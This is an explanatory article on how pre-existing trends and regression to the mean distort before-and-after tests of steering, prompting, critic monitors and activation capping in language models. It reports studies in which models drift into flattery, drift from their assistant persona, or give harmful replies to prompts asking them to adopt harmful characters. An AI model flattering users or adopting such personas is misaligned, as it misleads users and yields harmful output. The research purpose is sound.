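# Pre-existing trends as a confound in before-and-after tests of interventions on AI models

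## What a before-and-after comparison can and cannot show

A before-and-after comparison is the simplest way to test an intervention, meaning a deliberate change to an AI model or its input at a known moment. The researcher measures a behaviour before and after the change and subtracts the first measurement from the second. The difference equals the effect of the intervention only if the behaviour would otherwise have stayed the same. This is often not true of language models, whose behaviour can drift within a single answer, over a conversation, during training and between releases. The trend confound is the part of the difference that comes from movement already under way before the intervention.

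Suppose a chatbot's replies grow more flattering turn by turn. A grader scores each reply for flattery from 0 to 1, and the scores climb from 0.30 in the first reply to 0.50 in the fifth. At turn six a researcher switches on an internal "flattery" feature, and by turn nine the score is 0.70. The score has risen by 0.20 since turn five, but it rose by the same amount over the four turns before that, when the feature was off. The later rise therefore doesn't show whether the feature had any effect.

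### Features, steering and other interventions

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from all the text so far, then the software draws one, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. In a chat, that text includes the user's messages and the model's earlier replies, so a compliment in the reply at turn three is part of the input at turn four and can make another compliment more likely. Because the input keeps changing, the model's behaviour can change during a chat even though its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same.

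The model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. A feature is a direction in the space of those numbers that tends to be active when a particular concept or behaviour is present. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) looked for features halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from the AI company Anthropic. They trained a second, smaller network to rebuild each activation vector x as a weighted sum, x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant, each d is a feature's direction and each f is that feature's strength on the current token. A penalty during training keeps most of the strengths at zero. Their largest version had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active per token. Some features concerned sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user.

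To justify a feature label such as "flattery", Templeton and colleagues require that the concept be present in the text whenever the feature is active, and that changing the feature's strength change the output accordingly. The second test is an intervention, so a researcher who misjudges its effect can also misjudge what the feature represents.

Steering means changing a model's activations along a chosen direction while it generates text. The researcher usually picks a concept, computes a vector v for it (for instance by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on a contrasting prompt) and adds a multiple of v at certain layers (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, *From Weights to Activations*, 2026). An activation h then becomes h + αv, where the coefficient α sets the strength. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), for example, reports that vectors for critical roles such as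 a sceptic or a judge reduce sycophancy in the Gemma and Qwen models. The mean reductions were 68% and 98% as large as those from a vector built to reduce sycophancy specifically, though the coefficients still needed tuning for each task.

Instead of adding to a feature's strength, a researcher can fix it at a constant value, whatever the text would have produced. *Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet*, a summary from the United Nations University, describes this operation on a sycophantic-praise feature, which the experimenters held at five times its normal level to exaggerate the behaviour. Adding and fixing have different effects when a trend is under way. If the feature is already growing stronger each turn, adding a constant leaves that growth in place, while fixing the strength removes it. A modest fixed value could hold the feature below the level it would have reached without the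 intervention.

Ostermann and colleagues sort interventions by what they change. Fine-tuning alters the weights through further training, prompting alters the input, and steering alters the activations. The provider of a system already in use can also update the model by replacing its weights with another set. Steering and prompting are easy to undo, unlike fine-tuning, but their effects can persist in a conversation. Switching the flattery feature off at turn ten stops the change to the activations, but the replies from turns six to nine remain in the text and continue to influence later replies.

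### The quantity that the comparison leaves out

Statisticians define a causal effect as Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is a system's outcome with the intervention and Y(0) is the same system's outcome at the same moment without it. In the flattery case, Y(1) at turn nine is the observed 0.70. Y(0) is the score at turn nine in the untreated continuation, where the same conversation runs from turn five onwards with the feature off. Because the software draws tokens at random, the conversation could have continued in many ways, so both quantities make most sense as averages over the possible continuations.

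The before-and-after comparison subtracts the level at turn five from Y(1) at turn nine, using the earlier level in place of Y(0). The two measurements alone do not justify this substitution. If flattery would have reached 0.70 by turn nine anyway, switching on the "flattery" feature had no effect. If flattery would have stopped rising at turn five, the feature produced the whole 0.20 increase. If flattery would have risen to 0.80, the feature made the replies less flattering than they would otherwise have been, even though the raw difference suggests the opposite. The error always equals the change that would have occurred between the two turns without the intervention.

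This is confounding, which occurs when something besides the intervention differs between the two conditions and also affects the outcome. Here the other difference is time, because the replies without the feature all come earlier in the conversation than the replies with it. More data of the same kind will not help, since a thousand conversations with the feature switched on at turn six would only give a very precise average of the effect and the trend added together.

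Health services researchers have long faced this problem. In *How to study improvement interventions*, Portela, Pronovost and colleagues (2015) describe the uncontrolled before-and-after study as a simple design that assumes any difference afterwards is due to the intervention. They write that its drawback is ignoring secular trends, which are changes happening at the same time regardless of the intervention. Their example of a randomised trial tested a programme to reduce bloodstream infections in intensive care. Earlier before-and-after studies had shown the programme to be effective, but investigators ran the trial to find out whether the programme had caused the improvement.

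A before-and-after comparison shows whether a behaviour changed, in which direction and by how much. If the behaviour would otherwise have stayed level, the comparison also gives the causal effect of the intervention. Some experiments on models meet that condition by design. If a researcher puts the same question to the same fixed model in a fresh conversation each time, first without a feature and then with it, nothing carries over between answers and the order of the runs does not matter. The earlier answers are then a real sample of Y(0), the outcome without the intervention. When the "before" and "after" are successive stages of one process, however, the behaviour may already have been changing. With a model, unlike with patients on a hospital ward, a researcher can address this by copying the conversation at, say, turn five and continuing it both with and without the intervention (branching).

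### Four time scales on which behaviour moves by itself

The shortest scale is a single response. Each sentence becomes input for the next, so an answer that opens with doubts may grow more confident, and one that opens with praise may add more of it. If a researcher switches on a feature halfway through a paragraph and compares the two halves, the difference may therefore reflect how the text was already changing rather than the effect of the feature.

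The next scale up is the turns of a conversation, which are more complicated because the user is also responding to the model. A user who receives flattery may write back more warmly, and that warmer message then affects the model's next reply.

A model's weights change at every training step, so a behaviour can be rising or falling well before anyone alters the data. If an engineer adds examples of blunt feedback at step 10,000 and flattery is lower at step 12,000, it may have been falling since step 5,000.

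An AI product's behavior changes over calendar time mainly because the provider replaces the model behind it while keeping the product's name. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, scored 8,830 responses from eight variants of Google's Gemini models, spread over three generations, on a sycophancy scale from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview 1.42, but the 2.5 generation between them was markedly more sycophantic. A company that added an instruction against flattery to its prompt in the same month it moved from 2.5 to 3.0 would have seen sycophancy fall even if the instruction did nothing. A company that added the instruction while moving from 2.0 to 2.5 could have concluded that it had increased sycophancy.

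### How conversations move when nobody intervenes

The most direct evidence is at the conversational scale. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions, found that 6.99% of responses in multi-turn conversations were sycophantic, compared with 2.53% of single-turn responses. The gap appeared in four of the five models; the fifth, GPT-OSS-120B, stayed below 1% in both settings. However, these figures compare two formats and do not show how sycophancy changes from one turn to the next.

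In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) tested whether conversations between models settle into attractors, stable sets of behaviours that depend on the model and very little on the topic. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns each. The pairs were either two copies of one model ("self-play") or two different models ("mixed-play"). Ko and Geiping told one debater to support a proposition and the other to oppose it, then traced the debate without intervening again.

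Ko and Geiping converted each reply into a vector of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted the average for its topic. The self-play conversations began in a shared region of this space and then separated, with each model's conversations moving towards their own region. By the last turn, the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model was 1.5 to 4.1 times the average squared distance among its own endpoints. The researchers found the same pattern when they removed the opposing roles and when they repeated some of the runs with different random seeds.

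A separate language model graded the replies on stylistic traits. Between the first three turns and the last three, average agreement with the previous speaker rose from 0.279 to 0.688 on a scale from −1 to 1. Positive sentiment rose from 0.156 to 0.479, and the share of direct rebuttal fell from 0.157 to 0.061. In a debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite stopped arguing and began exchanging near-identical compliments, much as in the flattery case above but with no feature switched on.

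Flattery did not rise everywhere, though. The grader counted praise of the other speaker or of the conversation itself, from 0 to 1:

| Model | First three turns | Last three turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.354 | 0.532 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.336 | 0.540 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.352 | 0.535 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.350 | 0.165 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.352 | 0.145 |
| Nemotron | 0.404 | 0.281 |

Five of the six models started within 0.02 of one another and ended far apart. Their early levels therefore gave almost no guidance about how each model would continue untreated, which is what a before-and-after comparison uses them to estimate. If someone had switched on an inert feature halfway through these debates, the comparison would have made it appear to increase flattery in GPT-4o mini and reduce it in Claude Haiku.

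Ko and Geiping account for pre-existing trends when they estimate how one model influences another. They measure how much a model's flattery changes during a debate with a different model, then subtract the change during self-play. On that measure, having Claude Haiku as a partner lowered the growth of flattery by 0.201 on average, and having Qwen 3.5 raised it by 0.117. These figures come from debates between models, scored by an automated grader, and conversations with human users may drift at a different pace or in a different direction. The debates still show that a model's behavior can change substantially without any intervention partway through.

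Drift need not continue indefinitely. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far a model's behaviour departs from that of a reference model, GPT-4.1, as a conversation lengthens. At each turn they gave both models the same history and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the probabilities each assigned to possible next tokens. This is the sum of q·log(q/p) over all tokens, where q is the tested model's probability and p is the reference's. It is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. In one task, the tested model rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules of length and tone while new requests asked for more informal writing. In the other, it played a customer dealing with a simulated shop or airline.

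Without intervention, the divergence fluctuated around a level particular to each model and did not keep growing. Dongre and colleagues interpret that level as an equilibrium with a restoring force. They regress each turn's change in divergence on its current value, ΔD = a + bD, where a negative slope b means that high values tend to come down again. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because pure noise around a constant average, without a restoring force, would also give a slope near −1, and four of their six fitted slopes lie between −0.96 and −1.25. The absence of steady growth does not depend on the regression, since it is visible in the raw trajectories.

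In other runs of the customer task, the researchers inserted reminders of the original goal at turns four and seven. Average divergence was 6% to 12% lower with reminders than without, depending on the model. The effect on the fitted equilibria was less consistent. With reminders, the estimate fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70-billion-parameter one, although the paper's text describes a consistent fall.

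A before-and-after comparison works best when the trajectory has settled, because the earlier level is then a fair estimate of Y(0). In the runs that Dongre and colleagues did without reminders, the trajectory had settled only roughly. Divergence sometimes fell slightly towards the end, and a grader's scores for how well the replies fitted the customer's goal stayed level or rose slightly. Someone who compared early and late turns in the reminder runs alone would have credited the reminders with that improvement as well. Dongre and colleagues had both sets of runs, so they could compare them over the same turns.

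## How a trend already under way is counted as an effect

When the untreated trajectory is a straight line, a short formula gives the size of the trend confound. Suppose a score changes by d at every step, and a researcher takes m measurements, starts the intervention, then takes n more. The score at step t is a + dt before the intervention and a + dt + τ after it, where a is a constant and τ is the true effect. The earlier measurements fall at steps 1 to m, so their average position is (m + 1)/2. The later ones fall at steps m + 1 to m + n, so their average position is m + (n + 1)/2. Those two positions lie (m + n)/2 steps apart, and the trend moves the score by d at each step. Subtracting the earlier average from the later one therefore gives

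τ + d(m + n)/2.

A score might rise 3 points a turn, reading 30, 33, 36, 39 and 42 over five turns. If a researcher then switches on a feature that does nothing, the score continues through 45, 48, 51, 54 and 57. The average is 36 before the switch and 51 after it, so the feature appears to add 15 points, which is 3 × (5 + 5)/2.

Collecting more conversations doesn't change this error, and making each conversation longer increases it. With ten turns on each side, the same inert feature appears to add 30 points. If each score carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 5, the standard error of the difference falls from 3.2 points to 2.2, so the researcher becomes more confident in an estimate whose error has doubled. Comparing only the last turn before the switch with the first turn after it reduces the error from the trend to 3 points, but raises the standard error to 7.1 and misses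 any effect that takes several turns to build.

The formula can be checked against data from a British health policy. From April 2004 the United Kingdom paid family doctors up to 25% more for meeting quality targets. *History Bias, Study Design, and the Unfulfilled Promise of Pay-for-Performance Policies* (Naci and Soumerai, 2016) reproduces monthly figures for the share of patients who began drug treatment for high blood pressure. That share averaged 8.6% over the 39 months before the policy and 10.2% over the next 29, an apparent gain of 1.6 percentage points. It was already rising by about 0.05 points a month before the policy, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.05 × (39 + 29)/2, or 1.7 points, even if the policy had no effect. The original study, which followed 400,000 patients, found no detectable effect of the policy.

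In simulated clinical trials, too, the bias grows in proportion to the trend. *Including non-concurrent control patients in the analysis of platform trials* examines trials that add a new treatment partway through and compare it with a control group that includes patients enrolled before that treatment was added. Under one method of analysis, the largest bias was 0.007, 0.015, 0.022 and 0.030 for linear trends of 2%, 4%, 6% and 8%. Trends that arrived as a sudden step gave about twice as much bias.

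### Effects invented, hidden and reversed

Because the formula adds the trend to the true effect, the result depends on the sign and size of both. In the ten-turn example, where the trend contributes +15 points, four interventions would produce these results:

| True effect | Before-and-after difference | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +15 | An effect invented |
| −15 | 0 | An effect hidden |
| −10 | +5 | The sign reversed |
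| +10 | +25 | A real effect overstated |

A falling trend produces the opposite error. The estimate has the correct sign when the effect and the trend point the same way, or when the effect is the larger of the two. Schmidt (2017), in *Randomised and non-randomised studies to estimate the effect of community-level public health*, accordingly considers a before-and-after study without a control group suitable only for large effects, and preferably for naturally stable outcomes. A researcher without an estimate of d cannot tell whether an effect is large enough for such a study.

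A before-and-after comparison can severely overstate an effect. Naci and Soumerai describe a randomised trial that offered some doctors up to $1,024 for each patient who reached a cholesterol target. Over a year, average LDL cholesterol fell by 27.9 mg/dL among those doctors' patients and by 25.1 mg/dL in the control group, where nobody received payments. Researchers who studied only the doctors offered payments would have attributed the whole 27.9 mg/dL fall to the scheme. That is about ten times the difference between the groups, which was 2.8 mg/dL and not statistically significant.

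In *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*, Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015) collected four hospital and clinic studies in which treated and untreated sites improved together, a pattern they call a rising tide. One was a trial of emergency teams for patients whose condition was deteriorating. In hospitals with the teams, the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unplanned intensive-care admissions and unexpected deaths fell by 0.39 per 1,000 admissions, which looks like a benefit. But it fell by 1.41 in hospitals without them, so comparing the two groups reverses the sign of the estimated effect. The difference between the groups could easily be chance (p = 0.30), so it is not good evidence that the teams did harm.

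### Features that rise along with the behaviour

Work on features is especially prone to spurious effects because researchers choose a feature to test by looking for a direction whose activity follows the behaviour. In a conversation that grows more flattering, any feature that strengthens turn by turn will qualify, including one that responds to the length of the conversation or the warmth of the user. Two quantities that each rise in a straight line have a correlation of exactly 1, even if they are unrelated. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to reduce false statements, therefore treats an internal representation that predicts a label as only a candidate for intervention.

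Flattery was already rising when the researchers switched the feature on, so a further rise is about equally probable whether the feature drives flattery or does nothing. An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first, so the further rise gives little or no support to either. Only a comparison with how flattery would have changed with the feature left off can show which is right.

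According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a steering experiment can establish that p(y | do(h := h + αv)), the probability of an output y when the vector v is added to the activation h with strength α, varies with α. The claim is about changing α while holding everything else the same, but comparing turn nine of a conversation with turn five changes both α and the preceding text. Even a well-controlled result shows only that v can control the behaviour. To conclude that the model itself uses v to represent flattery, a researcher would need further evidence, such as the same effect in quite different contexts.

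*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction that separates a model's activations when it acts as an ordinary assistant from its activations when it plays other characters. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, three models drifted away from the assistant end during therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI, but stayed close to it when helping with code or writing. In a separate two-turn test, a position further from the assistant end on the first turn correlated with more harmful replies on the second (r = 0.39 to 0.52). But the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. A distressed message could therefore both shift the model's position and make a harmful reply more likely, without the shift causing the harm.

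The causal evidence in *The Assistant Axis* comes from a different comparison, between steered and unsteered replies to the same prompts. The researchers gave each model 1,100 prompts telling it to adopt a character likely to help with harmful requests. Without steering, 65.3% to 88.5% of the replies were harmful, depending on the model. Steering towards the assistant end of the axis reduced the rate significantly. Because the prompts were the same, drift over a conversation cannot explain the reduction.

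A feature's relation to behaviour can also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction that separates factual from non-factual answers in the model Gemma 3. They then replayed a scripted conversation about whether the model is conscious. Factual answers to questions on that topic moved to the non-factual side of the direction, while answers to basic science questions stayed roughly in place. Steering along a single direction also had very different effects at different points in a conversation. The true effect τ may therefore depend on the turn at which the researcher intervenes, so a result from a fresh conversation does not reliably predict the effect of the same steering at turn six.

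### Ceilings and S-shaped curves

A score with a maximum cannot keep rising in a straight line. If the scale in the ten-turn example stopped at 48, the last five scores would be 45, 48, 48, 48 and 48, and the inert feature would appear to add 11.4 points instead of 15. A researcher who corrected for the trend by subtracting 15 would conclude that the feature had lowered the score by 3.6. The formula d(m + n)/2 gives the bias only for a straight-line trend. For a trajectory of any shape, the bias is what the later scores would have averaged without the intervention, minus the average of the earlier scores.

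Many behaviours follow an S-shaped curve as context accumulates. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, filled the context of Llama 3.1 8B with up to 128 questions and answers in keeping with a persona, such as a narcissist. The probability that the model would answer the next question in the same manner rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. They describe the curve with

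log(p/(1 − p)) = b + γN^(1−c) + ks,

where p is that probability, N is the number of examples and s is the strength of steering. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. The left-hand side is known as the log-odds. Predictions from this model correlated with held-out results at 0.98 on average over five personas, though it describes average behaviour better than individual replies.

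In this model steering adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, and what that does to the probability depends on the starting point. Adding 1 raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but it raises 5% only to 13% and 95% only to 98%. The trend confound varies in the same way. In the table below, the log-odds rise by 1 a turn for ten turns, and the researcher switches on an inert feature after the fifth:

| Probability over the ten turns | Average before | Average after | Apparent effect |
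|---|---|---|---|
| From near 0% to 50% | 0.2% | 19.1% | +18.9 points |
| From 2% to 99% | 19.1% | 90.8% | +71.7 points |
| From 50% to near 100% | 80.9% | 99.8% | +18.9 points |

In the top row the probability stays below 1% for the first five turns, so a researcher could easily mistake the start of the curve for a stable behaviour. In the bottom row a ceiling hides nearly all of a real intervention's effect. A feature that added 1 to the log-odds would raise the later average by about 0.1 points, while the trend would still contribute 18.9. Chen and colleagues describe a similar limit in health care, where general improvement can leave an intervention little room to show an effect.

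### An experiment in which helpful prompts look harmful

Chen and colleagues add that a trend can also be downward, in which case an intervention may succeed by stopping the decline. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on simulated students. Researchers use simulated students to test tutoring software, and this only works if the model stays in character. Leins and colleagues told a model to play a student with moderate or strong symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and to chat about the school day with a friend, played by another model.

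They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each, with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 taking turns as the student. After every four messages, the same four models rated the latest segment on 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, without seeing the persona's instructions. They averaged the four models' ratings for each symptom and added up the results, which gave a score from 0 to 54 at each of seven points in the conversation.

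The experiment had six arms of 200 conversations. In two of them, the researchers inserted either the whole persona description again or a two-sentence reminder of it after the second, fourth and sixth measurement points. In two others, they inserted the same texts only when the score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. This trigger can also introduce regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. The fifth arm used the same trigger, but a separate model compared each symptom's current rating with its first one and wrote a new two-to-four-sentence instruction on what the student should express more or less strongly. The control arm received no added prompts.

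| Arm | First score | Last score | Before-and-after change | Change relative to control | Reduction in later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 27.5 | 7.6 | −19.9 | – | – |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | −13.1 | +6.8 | 35% |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | −16.0 | +3.9 | 22% |
| Full persona, triggered | 26.2 | 12.9 | −13.3 | +6.6 | 38% |
| Short reminder, triggered | 26.6 | 10.6 | −16.0 | +3.9 | 27% |
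| Behaviour-specific instruction, triggered | 26.6 | 18.9 | −7.7 | +12.2 | 87% |

Symptoms faded by 7.7 points in the behaviour-specific arm and by 19.9 points in the control arm over the same period. Subtracting the control arm's change from the treated arm's, a method called difference-in-differences, gives a 12.2-point benefit. Without the control arm, the 7.7-point drop would suggest that the instructions had failed, or had even made the model worse at its role. The subtraction also reverses the sign of the change in the other four treated arms.

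The last column comes from a statistical model of the trajectories. The control arm fell steeply between the first two measurement points and more slowly afterwards, so Leins and colleagues estimated a separate rate for each phase. From the second measurement point onwards, the control arm lost 2.39 points per measurement point and the behaviour-specific arm lost 0.32. At that rate, the behaviour-specific arm lost only about 1.6 points after its first possible intervention. It had therefore lost roughly 6 of the 7.7 points it lost overall before any instruction could have had an effect. A researcher using the second measurement point as the baseline would have judged the instructions nearly useless instead of harmful.

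The control arm accounts for the trend, but some doubt remains about what the 12.2 points mean. The instructions targeted the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored, so the model may have learned to display those symptoms without becoming a more faithful student overall. The judges agreed closely, but they were the same models that played the students, and no human raters checked them. The arm with the advantage also differed from the others in several ways at once, including an extra model and more detailed information, so the researchers can't say which difference produced the advantage.

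Leins and colleagues also compared intervals between measurements within the treated conversations. In the arm with scheduled reminders, the score fell by an average of 4.77 points over intervals without a reminder and 0.55 points over intervals with one. With the full persona description, the corresponding changes were −5.19 and +0.82. They warn that these figures also reflect position in the conversation, because the intervals without a prompt include the steep initial decline.

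The control arm lost about 8 points in the first interval. If the reminder arm lost as much, its other two intervals without a reminder averaged a fall of about 3.2 points. Leaving out the first interval then shrinks the gap between intervals with and without a reminder from 4.2 points to about 2.6. The 3.2-point fall is still larger than the control arm's later rate of 2.39. One likely reason is that each reminder stayed in the model's input for only one reply, so the next interval included the loss of whatever the reminder had just restored.

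## When the behaviour itself triggers the intervention

In the simulated-student experiment, the same prompts did no better overall when drift in the score triggered them than when they followed a fixed schedule. Triggered interventions, which start because the measured behaviour has reached some level, are common in practice. For example, a researcher reading a transcript switches on a feature when the replies become interesting. Monitoring software adds a warning when a score passes a threshold, and a cap on activations changes them only when they leave a set range.

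A trigger based on the measured behaviour can bias a before-and-after comparison in either direction. Suppose the intervention starts when a flattery score is high. If flattery that has been rising tends to keep rising, the score would increase further without any intervention, so a feature meant to promote flattery looks stronger than it is and one meant to suppress it looks weaker. The bias reverses if the high score was a chance extreme, such as one gushing reply in an otherwise ordinary conversation, because the next reply will probably be less flattering anyway.

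### The size of regression to the mean

Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and a monitor intervenes whenever a score exceeds 65. That threshold is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and 6.7% of scores exceed it. Their average is

50 + 10 × φ(1.5)/(1 − Φ(1.5)) = 50 + 10 × 0.1295/0.0668 ≈ 69.4,

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. If each score is independent of the last, the next one averages 50. A useless intervention is therefore followed by a fall of about 19 points.

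Successive replies in a conversation usually resemble each other, which makes the fall smaller. If the correlation between successive scores is ρ, the next score keeps a fraction ρ of the excess on average, so the expected fall is (1 − ρ) × 19.4. With a correlation of 0.5, the average drops about 10 points, from 69.4 to 59.7. If each score depends only on the one before it, the average drops again to 54.9 on the following reply. A researcher could easily mistake this gradual decline for an effect that builds over several turns.

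None of this requires drift. With independent scores, about three-quarters of 20-turn conversations would cross 65 at least once by chance. Leaving the triggering score out of the baseline removes most of the error in that case. Some remains because the earlier scores must all have been below 65, or the monitor would have acted sooner. They therefore average 48.6, and an intervention with no effect appears to add 1.4 points.

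A conversation can also combine a trend with noise. If the underlying level of flattery rises by 2 points a turn, and triggering scores lie 6 points above that level on average, then the average change k turns after the trigger is 2k − 6. A feature with no effect would appear to lower flattery by 4 points after one turn, leave it unchanged after three, and raise it by 6 points after six.

### Speeding drivers and job trainees

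Connecticut had 324 road deaths in 1955, and at the end of the year its governor began a crackdown in which drivers caught speeding lost their licences. Deaths fell 12% to 284 in 1956, and the governor credited the crackdown. Campbell and Ross questioned that conclusion in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*. The high toll had probably prompted the crackdown, so some fall was likely the following year whatever the police did. Even if the underlying risk had stayed the same and deaths were independent events, the difference between two such years would have a standard deviation of about 25. A fall of 40 after an unusually bad year is therefore weak evidence of an effect.

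The same problem arises in health care when a service recruits patients after a crisis. *Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data* (Clarke, Conti and colleagues, 2019) discusses a study of older people who used hospitals less after joining a care coordination service. The study attributed the savings to the service. Clarke and colleagues point out that some patients may have joined after a health crisis and then returned to their usual state for unrelated reasons.

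Economists studying job training call their version of this problem Ashenfelter's dip. People's earnings tend to fall shortly before they enter a programme, since losing work is a common reason to seek training. If the loss is temporary, earnings will partly recover without the training. If it comes from a lasting decline, such as a shrinking industry, earnings may keep falling. Ashenfelter and Card (1985), in *Using the Longitudinal Structure of Earnings*, found permanent, transitory and trend-like differences between trainees and other workers. They estimated that a federal programme raised adult men's earnings by about $300 a year, but this estimate depended on assuming that earnings in the year before training determined who entered. The data were of limited use for choosing between that assumption and others about when people decided to join.

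*The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation* uses a large social experiment to estimate what applicants would have earned without training. Applicants who did not receive training also earned more afterwards. Comparison groups from outside the experiment had no dip in earnings, and most had no such growth either, so subtracting their change in earnings from the trainees' change still overstated the benefit of training. An untreated group is a valid comparison only if it has also met the condition that triggers the intervention.

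### A critic that interrupts agents

AI agents are models that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as web searches. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic, a small second model that monitors an agent and estimates the probability that the agent will fail. In most runs, when the estimate rose above 0.6, the software intervened by either undoing the agent's latest action and letting it try again, or keeping the action and adding a warning. It could intervene up to three times per task.

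The critic predicted failure well. Given one random step from a failed run and one from a successful run, it would rate the first as riskier about 94% of the time. Someone who examined only the interrupted runs would have seen some succeed after the critic had predicted failure, and might have credited the interruption. Vasudev and colleagues avoided this mistake by running the same tasks with and without the critic.

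Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without the critic, r the share of those failures that become successes with it, and d the share of the original successes that become failures. The critic adds pr to the success rate and removes (1 − p)d, so the net change is

pr − (1 − p)d.

This is positive when pr > d − pd, which rearranges to p(r + d) > d, and so to

p > d/(r + d).

If interruptions turn successes into failures at twice the rate they turn failures into successes, the critic helps only when the agent would fail more than two-thirds of its tasks without interruptions. A critic that predicts failure accurately can still do harm, because the agent may respond badly to being interrupted.

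The researchers tried three agents on HotPotQA (questions that require several facts), GAIA (general assistant tasks) and ALFWorld (simulated household chores). Each cell below gives the success rate without the critic, then the range over four versions of the intervention:

| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 49.7–54.7% | 18.9% → 8.9–14.5% | 5.8% → 6.9–8.6% |
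| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 66.7–70.3% | 34.4% → 23.3–31.1% | 14.7% → 13.4–15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 34.7–38.5% | 46.7% → 12.2–16.7% | 16.1% → 15.3–16.6% |

On HotPotQA the critic lowered MiniMax's score by about 26 percentage points, even in its least harmful versions. The only statistically clear gain was Qwen's on ALFWorld, where the best version added 2.8 points (p = 0.014). A 50-task pilot had pointed in that direction. The agent failed 89% of the pilot tasks, which is above the 82% threshold implied by a recovery rate of about 12% and a disruption rate of about 56%. But Qwen succeeded on only about five of the 50 tasks per run, so the disruption rate is a rough estimate. Vasudev and colleagues treat the 2.8-point gain as directional evidence, because their test could reliably detect only effects of about 4 points or more.

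Much of the harm came from interrupting agents that already had the right answer. In one HotPotQA task, the question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. Qwen had the answer immediately, but the critic intervened and Qwen began searching. The search triggered another intervention, and Qwen eventually ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax, the share of HotPotQA tasks with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

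Vasudev and colleagues also interrupted Qwen at random on HotPotQA, as often as the critic would have. Qwen succeeded on 49.0% of tasks with random interruptions, 51.0% when the critic chose the moments, and 57.0% without interruptions. The critic's choice of moments therefore made little difference to how much the interruptions reduced success.

The recovery and disruption rates are harder to interpret because an agent's runs vary by chance. A task that fails on one run may succeed on the next, and vice versa, so even a critic that did nothing would appear to rescue some tasks and spoil others. This is regression to the mean again, and over many tasks the two effects would cancel out, leaving the overall success rate unchanged. For Qwen on HotPotQA, picking the better of two runs would raise success from 57% to 68%. If both were ordinary runs without a critic, about a quarter of the failures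 (11 of every 43) became successes by chance. With the critic, only about 18% did, so those recoveries are not good evidence that it rescued anything.

The paper's pooled counts also conflict with its success rates. For Qwen on HotPotQA and GAIA, the paper counts 66 recoveries and 31 disruptions, which would mean a net gain, but every version of the intervention lowered success on both benchmarks. The success rates with and without the critic are more reliable evidence.

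### Capping drift along the Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* introduces activation capping, an intervention triggered by the model's internal state. To measure drift, the researchers first recorded conversations without intervening. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each reply, then over up to 100 conversations of the same type at the same turn. They projected this average onto the Assistant Axis to see how close the model was to its ordinary assistant behaviour.

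The cap changes an activation h according to

h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along it and τ is the threshold. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 10. At a position of 12 the minimum is 0, so nothing changes. At a position of 7 the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and moves the position up to 10. The researchers applied the cap at every token, in 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B.

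They set the threshold at the 25th percentile of positions in a large sample of replies, some from the ordinary assistant and some from the model playing other characters. That was close to the average position of ordinary assistant replies, so the cap probably altered many of those too, although Anthropic describes it in a summary of the work as acting only outside a normal range and leaving most behaviour untouched.

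In the main test, the researchers compared replies to the 1,100 harmful-character prompts described earlier, with and without the cap. They counted every reply, whether or not the cap had changed it, so the trigger could not influence which cases were compared. Capping reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% (roughly 50% in Anthropic's summary) without lowering overall performance on four capability tests. The researchers chose the layers and threshold partly by their results on these prompts, so the reduction might be somewhat smaller on new ones.

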